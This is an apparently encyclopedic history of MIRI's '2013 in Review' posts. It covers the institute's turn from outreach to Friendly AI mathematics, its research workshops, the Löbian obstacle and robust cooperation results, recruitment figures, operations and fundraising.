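# MIRI's "2013 in Review": how the former Singularity Institute judged its first year of Friendly AI research

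## Background: the Singularity Institute's change of course and the review of it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For some years it had put most of its effort into conferences, essays and other public outreach, but in early 2013 its leaders decided to concentrate on technical research, especially mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, reviewed the first year of this work in *2013 in Review*, a series of five blog posts published between December 2013 and April 2014.

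The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become better than people at designing intelligent machines and then repeatedly improve themselves. The institute worried that this could go badly for humanity, depending on the goals of the resulting machines. It wanted a stably self-improving AI with humane values, which it called "Friendly AI". Friendly AI research is work on the technical problems of designing one.

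### From one researcher to an outreach organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first mission statement was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings cited in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that from 2000 to 2004 the organisation was just Yudkowsky, doing early research. That simplifies a little, since the timeline also lists a volunteer coordinator and a programming language, Flare, which the institute began in 2001 and cancelled in 2003. But the first executive director, Tyler Emerson, didn't arrive until 2004. By 2006 the institute was putting more effort into outreach than research, and it continued to do so until early 2013.

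Part of the reason was that Yudkowsky's first attempts to win people over had gone badly. In the early years he argued publicly that controlling a superintelligent AI was an important problem. According to the Outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, this drew an audience interested in future technology but not particularly skilled at reasoning, and many of the replies he got resembled free association. One way to describe the trouble is "inferential distance", which LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines as the number of steps or concepts a person still needs before a point can get across. Yudkowsky responded by teaching the earlier steps first. He wrote the Sequences, a long series of online essays on how to think clearly, finished in 2009, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel begun in 2010. Both attracted people who wanted to reason better, and the institute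 found such people more likely to do something useful once they heard the case about AI.

Muehlhauser later called the two approaches direct and indirect outreach. Direct outreach means telling a general audience about MIRI's mission, the control of superintelligent AI. Indirect outreach means spreading other ideas that may shorten the inferential distance, such as applied rationality or effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

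Joshua Fox, a supporter who had come across the institute's website in 2005, did not see the need for its detour into rationality work. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of these organisations, Fox (2013) called that work a very successful way of bringing in committed people, but a distraction as a strategy against the danger from AI. Muehlhauser replied in the comments that the writings on AI had indeed brought in useful people, but not enough of them.

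The institute's largest direct outreach effort was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. By 2011 the conference drew about 1,000 people and coverage in *Time* and *The New York Times*, and it had begun to make a profit. Fox thought it had always been off-topic for the institute, because speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and even the institute's own people often strayed from AI.

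### The sale, the separation and the new name

The institute already wanted to do more research before it changed course in 2013. Its 2011 plan, published under an earlier president, Michael Vassar, listed solving open problems in Friendly AI theory as the first of three core strategies. The plan also mentioned the opportunity to hand rationality training to another organisation so that the institute could focus on Friendly AI. But it counted the Summit among the top priorities for 2011–2012. Muehlhauser, who had joined as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November.

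The institute spun off its rationality training first. It had run training camps in 2011, and in May 2012 it announced that the group taking them over would be called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's legal corporation took that name in July. CFAR still operated inside the institute through 2012, and their expenses and donations are hard to separate. The Fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that by 2013 CFAR had fully separate finances and that, as planned, some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality work had switched to funding CFAR.

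The institute next sold the Summit. Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, offered to buy the conference, and in mid-2012 the institute decided to negotiate. Muehlhauser dated the decision to cut outreach to that moment, but it was provisional, because the institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would help to produce the Summit for some further years. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the money would help the technical research programme grow, and that the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

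The institute had sold its brand and needed a new one. MIRI (2013) announced the present name on 30 January 2013 and explained why it was so general. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The announcement already included the phrase "a singular focus on research". A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a new website whose design reflected a shift "from 'movement-building' to technical research".

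### The strategy of April 2013

The institute still had to decide which research to do. After dozens of hours of planning between January and March 2013, and advice from more than 20 people outside the institute, it decided to put less effort into public outreach and to shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser set out both decisions on 13 April 2013 in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*.

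Muehlhauser gave two reasons for shifting away from outreach. It was unclear that more of it would achieve much beyond what the institute had already done, and two university groups with prestige that MIRI could not match, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had begun working in the same area. CSER was rather new to rely on, however. In February 2013 Muehlhauser had noted, in his comments on Fox's history, that it had received a lot of press but no funding yet.

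The argument about research starts from a division into three kinds.

- **Expository research** is the clear writing-up of ideas that someone has already worked out but not yet explained well. Muehlhauser counted it as research because organising and explaining such material often takes a good deal of research in itself.
- **Strategic research** asks how advanced AI is likely to develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. Forecasts of when AI will arrive belong here, as do studies of how fast it might then improve.
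- **Friendly AI research**, in the sense already given, works on the design of the AI itself.

In the third part of the review, MIRI called the distinction between the first two kinds "fuzzy". Muehlhauser also classified a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion as strategy, although Yudkowsky labeled it "open problem in Friendly AI #1".

The strategy post then divides Friendly AI research into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. Philosophy problems are so confusing that nobody yet knows how to state them crisply. The post's example is how to extrapolate human values, meaning how to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Mathematics problems are ones that someone can already state precisely. The institute hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems over time, and Muehlhauser pointed to earlier cases where this had happened.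 "Information" was a vague notion until Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical measure in 1948. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did something similar for rational choice, and Ray Solomonoff for induction, the drawing of general conclusions from limited evidence. MIRI used the term "open problem in Friendly AI" for a question from Friendly AI theory that is clear enough for outside researchers to work on.

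His example of a mathematics problem was the Löbian obstacle. It arises when an AI that acts only after proving an action safe tries to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. Before approving the successor, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Because the two share axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem shows that a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that statement for every P, because it could then prove falsehoods as well. It can prove such statements only about weaker systems. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) explains that, under the most obvious design, each new generation of AI would therefore be mathematically weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's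 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) treats the problem at length. "Tiling" refers to agents that approve the construction of others much like themselves, in a repeating pattern.

With these categories in place, Muehlhauser went through the alternatives to mathematics one at a time.

He thought expository work had been highly useful, because thousands of website visitors read it and staff sent it to dozens of interested contacts each month. But much of it already existed, and two large additions were on the way: a survey of proposals for handling AI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, and a book on superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. More expository work of the kind MIRI could easily pay for might add little.

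Strategic research was a harder case because he believed that good strategic work was highly valuable. Staff researcher Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of three months on it. It would still get only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons.

The first was that very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. The second was that nobody had contributed as much to the technical theory of Friendly AI as Yudkowsky, and the institute was becoming a hub for people who worked on it. The third was that well-defined problems could attract academic attention more easily than strategic work on AI risk, which crosses several disciplines, involves speculation and rests on assumptions that other researchers may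 not share. A mathematician with the right background can understand a well-defined problem quickly and may enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk.

Muehlhauser had a recent example of this last point. A small workshop in November 2012 had led to a result about truth in formal languages. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own definition of truth. The new result was that a language can still contain a function that assigns probabilities to its own sentences and describes those probabilities as precisely as one likes, though never quite exactly. Within hours of the draft's appearance on MIRI's blog, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's account, one reader pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as written, and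 others traced the fault to a missing symbol. This is good evidence that a precise result can attract skilled readers quickly, but it is a single case, and commenting on a draft is a much smaller commitment than working on the problem for a year.

MIRI chose mathematics over philosophy within Friendly AI for two of the same reasons, supply and academic attention. It did not cite comparative advantage here, presumably because Yudkowsky's lead covered both fields.

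Muehlhauser gave further reasons that October to a group that included Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that somebody needed to start making technical progress and that no one else would. He also expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing Friendly AI research. He added that his reasons differed somewhat from those of Yudkowsky, who had more definite expectations about how AI would develop.

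The strategy post ends with a plan for MIRI to hold several mathematics workshops, publish descriptions of open problems and host visiting fellows. MIRI might also hire mathematicians, "but we might not", which is much more cautious than the announcement of the Summit's sale four months earlier. Money was one constraint, but the larger reason for caution was that nobody at MIRI yet knew how to produce this kind of research efficiently. Muehlhauser wanted to test ideas about that quickly and cheaply, and a workshop with four to eight participants would cost only about $5,000. MIRI could vary the format and the guests to learn what worked well, and with whom, before committing to salaries.

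### The review as a document

Eight months later, Muehlhauser began to report on how the plan had gone. The first part of the review, on operations, came out on 20 December 2013. MIRI posted the outreach part on 20 January 2014 and the part on strategic and expository research on 8 February. The Friendly AI part followed on 18 February, according to MIRI's blog archive, and the fundraising part on 2 April.

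The review uses "2013" loosely. Most of its lists of publications and events follow the calendar year, but its fundraising figures run from March 2013 to the end of February 2014, because gifts from the winter appeal often arrive late. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives those months as the period of the whole 2013 review.

In the Operations part, which opens MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser warned that the review would be "mostly qualitative", because MIRI had not found numbers that tracked what it cared about. He also called it personal, because the staff held a variety of views and he would usually be speaking for himself. In the outreach part, he warned that data still to come might overturn its conclusions, though he thought a slight adjustment more likely. The Friendly AI part uses "Friendly AI research" to mean, with one exception, whatever Yudkowsky regarded as such, although his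 own work made up much of the programme.

Muehlhauser had promised a six-part review, ending with a strategic plan for mid-2014. The plan appeared in June 2014 as a separate post, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). In it he kept to the course of April 2013. MIRI would do even less public outreach, end most strategic research once a few pending projects were complete, and put more money and people into Friendly AI. He wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was now "time to scale".

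## Building a research programme from workshops and written problems

MIRI started its new programme by holding research workshops and writing descriptions of open problems for possible collaborators. Muehlhauser wanted these to help MIRI find people to hire for full-time work on Friendly AI, expose more researchers to the agenda, and make progress on the problems.

### The workshops

The idea came from the November 2012 trial, when four people worked in Berkeley for a week and found the result about truth and probability. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the participants in that workshop and the five that followed in 2013.

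| Workshop | Length | Participants | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 (trial) | 1 week | 4 | Löbian obstacle | "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on "Definability of Truth", robust cooperation and the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical omniscience | A limit on learning mathematical truths from examples |
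| September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems, some progress on formal decision rules |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical omniscience | Partial results that fed into December |
| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | Self-reflective agents, logical omniscience | Seven short technical reports |

Ordinary probability theory assumes "logical omniscience", meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No real reasoner does, so the participants looked for sensible ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The July result concerned a system that checks more and more numbers and becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property". The participants proved that it can end up giving zero probability to true statements of a more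 complicated form, such as "for every number there is a larger one with this property".

MIRI used the April workshop to find out quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. Only five of the 12 participants stayed for all three weeks. The workshop went well enough that MIRI decided to hold more, smaller ones on narrower topics. The July workshop was as small as MIRI had planned in April, but Muehlhauser thought it made less progress per day than April's. The last three workshops were shorter than April's but about as large, with 11 to 13 participants each. MIRI did not repeat the four-person format that had first suggested the strategy.

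### What the recruitment figures show

MIRI began taking workshop applications through its website in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227, not counting spam and applications from people plainly unable to do mathematical research. It was still processing 47 of them when its review appeared. It judged 60 of the other 180 promising, and 23 of those 60 applicants attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

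Thirty-five researchers took part in the five workshops of 2013, and 21 of them came only once. Seven more visited for the first day. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and three held faculty posts at assistant professor level or higher. MIRI asked first-time participants to rate how happy they were that they had come, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5.

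These figures show that MIRI could fill its workshops and that people enjoyed them. They are much weaker evidence that workshops are a good way to find researchers. MIRI decided for itself who was promising and published no criteria. It also had no results from another recruiting method, such as advertising a job, to compare with those of the workshops.

Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014. They turned out to be Benja Fallenstein, of the University of Bristol, and Nate Soares, who worked at Google. Fallenstein had already written about the Löbian obstacle before the April workshop, so Soares came closer to the kind of recruit MIRI was hoping for. He had prepared for the December workshop by working through several textbooks from a list of recommended courses on MIRI's website, and the list deserves some of the credit for his recruitment. The workshops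 served more as a long trial period for Fallenstein, who attended four of the five. MIRI had intended them partly for that purpose.

### How Löb's theorem blocks trust

The Löbian obstacle was the main topic of the programme, and it is easier to see exactly where the difficulty lies with a little notation. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. For any sentence φ, let □φ stand for the arithmetical sentence "T has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem then states:

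If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". It goes as follows.

1. Suppose T has a proof of L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". T can also check its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Together these give φ.
2. T can carry out the argument in step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. If T also proves □φ → φ, it can combine this with □L → □φ from step 2 and prove □L → φ. In words, that is "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
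4. T can check this proof too, which gives □L, and therefore φ.

Suppose that an agent and its successor both act only when T proves an action safe. By examining the successor's design, the first agent can establish that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. But it needs the stronger conclusion that b *is* safe, which requires proving "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

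The first agent could look for all those proofs in advance, but then it would have little reason to build a cleverer successor. It could also reason in a stronger system with an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy, but then each generation would again have to use a weaker system than the last.

In April the participants improved "parametric polymorphism", a partial way around this that Fallenstein had devised. It adds to T an unspecified whole number K and an axiom that, as long as K is above zero, anything provable in the new system is true once K−1 replaces K. If the successor proves that an action is safe for K steps, the first agent can conclude that it is safe for K−1 steps. Someone outside the system can see that K may be arbitrarily large, so the chain can go on for any number of steps, but the agents themselves cannot prove this. It is also unclear what K would mean to a real agent.

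"Definability of Truth" replaces proof with probability. Suppose an agent considers the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The sentence is true if the agent assigns it 29% and false if the agent assigns it 30%. The paper lets the agent know its own probabilities only approximately, so the agent can be certain that its probability for this sentence lies between 29.99% and 30.01% while remaining unsure which side of 30% it is on. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, brought the idea to the trial workshop, and the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop should have ended, they found one that seemed to work. They had shown that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute it, and they had not yet designed an agent that could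 use it to trust a successor.

### How the same theorem produces cooperation

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier writers had shown that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but such a program defects against any program written even slightly differently.

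FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided that those axioms prove only truths. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each is searching for a proof about a program that is doing the same. One might expect both searches to fail.

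Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Arithmetic can establish both of these steps from the source code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves "A and B". Each program finds the proof it needs, and they cooperate.

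The same implication, "if this is provable, it is true", causes trouble for the agent and its successor because the agent has no independent grounds for it. The implication is true for the FairBots because they are built so that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation.

Vladimir Slepnev, who came to the September workshop, had proved the theorem about two FairBots before 2013 in an unpublished draft, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge. The April participants built on a framework by Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin, and their paper gives a general theory of such programs. It also introduces PrudentBot, which corrects a weakness in FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect at no risk. PrudentBot keeps FairBot's test but cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would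 defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

### Where these problems stand now

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Andrew Critch, who had attended the April and July workshops, adapted Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two copies of a limited FairBot also cooperate, as long as the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues put the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. It is still unclear how high the limit has to be, and in *Math for AI safety* (2026), Levine lists calculating an explicit value for one particular proof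 system as an open problem.

The work on probability led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016. Three of those co-authors, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, had attended workshops in 2013. Their algorithm treats each mathematical sentence as a stock whose price is the sentence's probability. It must set prices so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Pennsylvania's *Logic and Computation Seminar* (2016), Critch explained that the algorithm learns to trust itself, because it comes to give high probability to the accuracy of its own predictions. Logical induction is much closer to a usable method than the 2012 result, which came with no algorithm.

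Logical induction did not settle the original question about successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to it in *Understanding Trust*, for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They showed that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best action as well as if it already knew which action that was, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have chosen it. They also limit each self-modification to a single future choice. They call the results sketches and write that theorems of this kind are a long way from practical advice.

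Recent work on self-improving AI still treats the obstacle MIRI stated in 2013 as a real constraint. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason not to expect a system to certify its successor fully, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. The main advances on the problem have come from weakening the demand for proof.

### Writing the problems up

MIRI published four descriptions of open problems in 2013. An April paper by Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher, covered decision theory. The other three covered the Löbian obstacle, robust cooperation, and "naturalized induction", the problem of getting a learning algorithm to treat itself as part of the physical world it is learning about. MIRI also opened each workshop with a day or two of tutorials. In October, Christiano spoke at Harvard and Yudkowsky at MIT.

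Writing the paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researcher time. Yudkowsky brought a draft to the April workshop, revised it heavily in light of what happened there, and published it in June. MIRI wanted to spend less researcher time writing about naturalized induction, so Yudkowsky posted rough notes in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into clear posts for the website LessWrong. The first appeared in December 2013, and MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) announced three more in March. The arrangement saved researcher time, but it depended on finding people who could understand rough notes and explain them well, and MIRI hoped to hire more of them.

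Workshop results had also been slow to appear. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had written a report on the main result of the July workshop, but MIRI did not release it until December 2014, some 17 months later. At the December workshop, participants set aside time during the event and just afterwards to write up results while they were still fresh, as Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) listed all seven reports by the end of December.

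### As much as in the previous 13 years?

Muehlhauser's main claim about output was that MIRI had produced roughly as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000–2012 combined, and possibly more, though he called this a subjective impression. For the earlier period he listed a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. For 2013 he listed five papers and the seven December reports.

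That count is generous to 2013. In its review of 2014, MIRI counted ten technical papers and reports for 2013 and noted that seven were unusually short. The other three are Altair's paper, the one on the Löbian obstacle and "Definability of Truth". On this stricter count, MIRI published three full-length technical papers in 2013 and three in the previous 13 years. The total of ten leaves out the robust cooperation paper, but the list for 2014 includes a paper on the same subject.

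So the claim about public output is reasonable, but it is less impressive as a claim about progress. Muehlhauser wrote that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in 2000–2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Some of the 2013 papers also presented older ideas. The paper on the Löbian obstacle includes a method that Yudkowsky had worked out by 2009, Altair's paper restated a known problem more briefly and formally, and the central result of "Definability of Truth" dates from November 2012. A good part of what MIRI achieved in 2013 was making existing work available to others. MIRI had to do this to build a field, but it could not expect to repeat it every year because the stock of unpublished ideas was limited.

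### Lessons about researchers

Muehlhauser was least satisfied with the second of the three aims. The workshops and papers had introduced many researchers to the agenda, but fewer than he had hoped went on to work on it independently.

One explanation was the participants' inexperience, since nearly all were under 30 and had few publications. Muehlhauser thought more senior people would know more of the related results, have better research habits and find it easier to write for peer review.

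He also thought MIRI could present much of its work as ordinary research in logic, computer science, economics or philosophy. For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, Muehlhauser had found earlier related work. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, is close to a problem faced by the "Gödel machine", which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the machine as a system that rewrites its own code once it has found a suitable proof. Bas Steunebrink, who had worked with Schmidhuber on such systems, came to the Oxford workshop. The mathematician Nik Weaver wrote a paper in response to the one on the Löbian obstacle and gave a tutorial on it in December.

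But Muehlhauser also found that people made more progress when they thought of their work as Friendly AI research. Someone looking for a publishable theorem could spend a long time on questions that seemed close to MIRI's but were no use to it. This counts against one of his reasons for choosing mathematics, that a mathematician could help without caring about AI risk. However, his evidence is not very strong, because the people most committed to the mission had probably also spent the longest on the problems, and Yudkowsky's view of the field largely determined what counted as progress.

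The most common complaint from the top researchers he approached was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding. He had long thought so himself. If they were right, MIRI's writing may have contributed as much to the shortage of independent work as other people's motives did.

### What MIRI changed in 2014

By the time Fallenstein and Soares joined the staff in April 2014, MIRI had concluded that the workshops were a poor way for new people to contribute to research. In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI reported that newcomers needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could add much. It held only one research workshop that year, in May, and all nine participants had attended one before. This left the staff more time to write up results and recruit. In the summer of 2015, MIRI taught newcomers separately in six introductory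 workshops.

MIRI also began to support MIRIx, a programme of independently organised groups that met to study and discuss MIRI's research. By early 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. A discussion at a Seattle meeting led to *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a post that explores the ideas in "Definability of Truth". In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein outlined MIRI's whole technical agenda and the reasons for it. The paper covers the problems of 2013 under headings such as decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", which concerns how an agent can trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict.

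MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports for 2014, compared with ten for 2013. The 14 include the delayed report from July 2013 and Bensinger's series of posts, so the real increase in new results is hard to judge. The number of researchers grew more slowly than planned. Muehlhauser wrote that the research programme's growth in 2014 had fallen short of his goals, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment projects.

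## Running, publicising and funding the institute

When MIRI turned to research, its executives still lost a lot of time to paperwork. In MIRI's operations review, Muehlhauser recalled that in mid-2012 a simple task could require four documents that nobody had written. He had to supply the information from memory, and might then find that the payroll system would not load a report he needed. By December 2013 such tasks were much easier, and he could delegate more of them.

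### Better systems, but no measurements

MIRI made these improvements with roughly the same number of operations staff. It moved to a larger office near the University of California's Berkeley campus and began tracking how many hours each major project took. It also won an exemption from the annual limit on H-1B visas, which allow US employers to hire skilled foreign workers. The exemption let MIRI get visas for two existing staff members, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, and made it easier to recruit researchers from abroad.

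Contractors did more than 2,500 hours of work for MIRI in 2013, somewhat more than one full-time job. Over 450 people signed up on MIRI's volunteer website, but together they gave only about 25 hours a month, or between three and four minutes each. Muehlhauser was not sure that the site was worth the time it took to run. He could raise the question because someone had counted the volunteers' hours, but MIRI had no comparable figures for the value of its main work.

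Muehlhauser thought the improvements had taken too much of his time and that of Louie Helm, the deputy director. Bourgon and Vermeer took over most of this work only in the last few months of the year, and Muehlhauser wished he had given Bourgon more responsibility sooner. He had also handled the on-site logistics of some research workshops himself, and thought he should have let others do it, even if they did it slightly less well.

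As a result, he and Helm made little progress on measuring MIRI's results or experimenting to find which methods worked best. This was a serious gap, because MIRI's April 2013 strategy had relied on testing ideas quickly and cheaply.

Muehlhauser admitted that lack of time was only part of the explanation, because he had also never set deadlines for the work on measurement. The goal "Make progress figuring out how to measure progress" had felt too abstract for a deadline, and MIRI's ordinary projects had usually seemed more urgent. He called these poor reasons and promised that in 2014 he would delegate more, put measurement ahead of some other projects, and set regular deadlines for concrete steps. MIRI was also trying out a system used at Intel and Google, in which each objective is paired with a few measurable results. He did not intend to hire more full-time operations staff unless MIRI's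 operations grew significantly.

MIRI had four operations staff and one researcher, Yudkowsky, at the end of 2013. In MIRI's Friendly AI review, Muehlhauser argued that a research institute should not be afraid of such a ratio. He reasoned that good operations staff are easier to find than people who can do Friendly AI research, so an institute should hire enough operations staff to free its researchers from writing grant proposals, organising events and compiling bibliographies. He contrasted this with universities, which give some of their best researchers heavy teaching and administrative duties.

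The argument is reasonable, but the ratio makes MIRI look more bureaucratic than it was. Muehlhauser counted himself among the operations staff, although he wrote a good deal of MIRI's strategic research. After Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014, the same four people supported three researchers.

Spending figures can be similarly misleading. MIRI's tax return for 2014, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists $480,755 under management and $418,511 under programmes, but the management figure includes nearly all of MIRI's rent and $107,971 in legal fees.

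If anything, MIRI had too few operations staff. It was short-staffed in 2014, and Muehlhauser was still looking for more operations people when he reviewed that year. In hindsight, he should probably have started hiring them in December 2013.

### What outreach achieved

MIRI cut its outreach in 2013 as planned, and with no Singularity Summit that year it did little direct outreach. In MIRI's outreach review, Muehlhauser reported that the new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, about twice as many as the old one. Staff gave talks at two universities, three technology companies and the Effective Altruism Summit, to about 200 people in total by his recollection. About 65 people came to an event to mark MIRI's new name, and about 75 to a launch event for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. Most guests at these two events were already close friends of MIRI,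 and neither event led to a major press story.

Muehlhauser thought the website was clearly worthwhile. He also knew that the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, where the audience needed less background explanation, had brought in some donations. He had no specific evidence that the other talks had done more than keep MIRI in touch with its supporters. Conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to have achieved almost nothing.

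Muehlhauser was much more positive about indirect outreach. Yudkowsky wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* while MIRI paid his salary, and MIRI distributed more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. Staff also wrote several substantial posts for LessWrong, though Muehlhauser found their effects hard to measure. Carl Shulman did research and career counselling for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism. Muehlhauser wrote that Shulman's work had measurably increased the money and attention going to long-term philanthropy, including work on controlling superintelligent AI, but he published no figures.

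His main evidence was that the novel had become the most common starting point for people who helped MIRI, followed by the Sequences. When someone first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends or the work of either. He became more confident that certain kinds of indirect outreach worked better than direct outreach, and planned to do more of them in 2014.

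This method leaves out everyone who read the novel or heard a talk but never helped MIRI, so it can't show which audience was more likely to help. The audiences also differed greatly in size. Muehlhauser estimated from web traffic that the paperback alone was sending 100 to 400 people a month to the novel's website. Over a year, even the lower figure would be about six times the number who heard the talks. The novel could therefore have produced more helpers even if each person at a talk was more likely to become one.

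Muehlhauser also called some indirect outreach "pretty cost-effective" without estimating how much of Yudkowsky's time the new chapters had taken. The omission was important because Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher and four other people were supposed to protect his time.

According to MIRI's fundraising review, the institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or an earlier blog, *Overcoming Bias*, but only four through the novel.

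Both findings could be right. Muehlhauser's own enquiries covered anyone who had started to help, while the survey covered larger donors, who may have been older and known about MIRI for longer. But the findings support different ways of spending money. The survey is a good argument for publishing the Sequences as a book, which would take little of Yudkowsky's time, and a weaker one for paying him to write more fiction. His blog posts were also not all indirect outreach, since some argued about AI directly, including those in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly an intelligence explosion might happen.

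A list of first contacts also leaves out what later persuades people to donate. The anonymous supporter in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* discovered the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, but one of the main reasons this person came to trust MIRI was a critique of it by Holden Karnofsky. The donor thought several of Karnofsky's objections were plainly mistaken, and saw Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reject them for similar reasons. After four months of research and thought, the donor gave money because of a summer fundraising drive in which other donors matched each gift.

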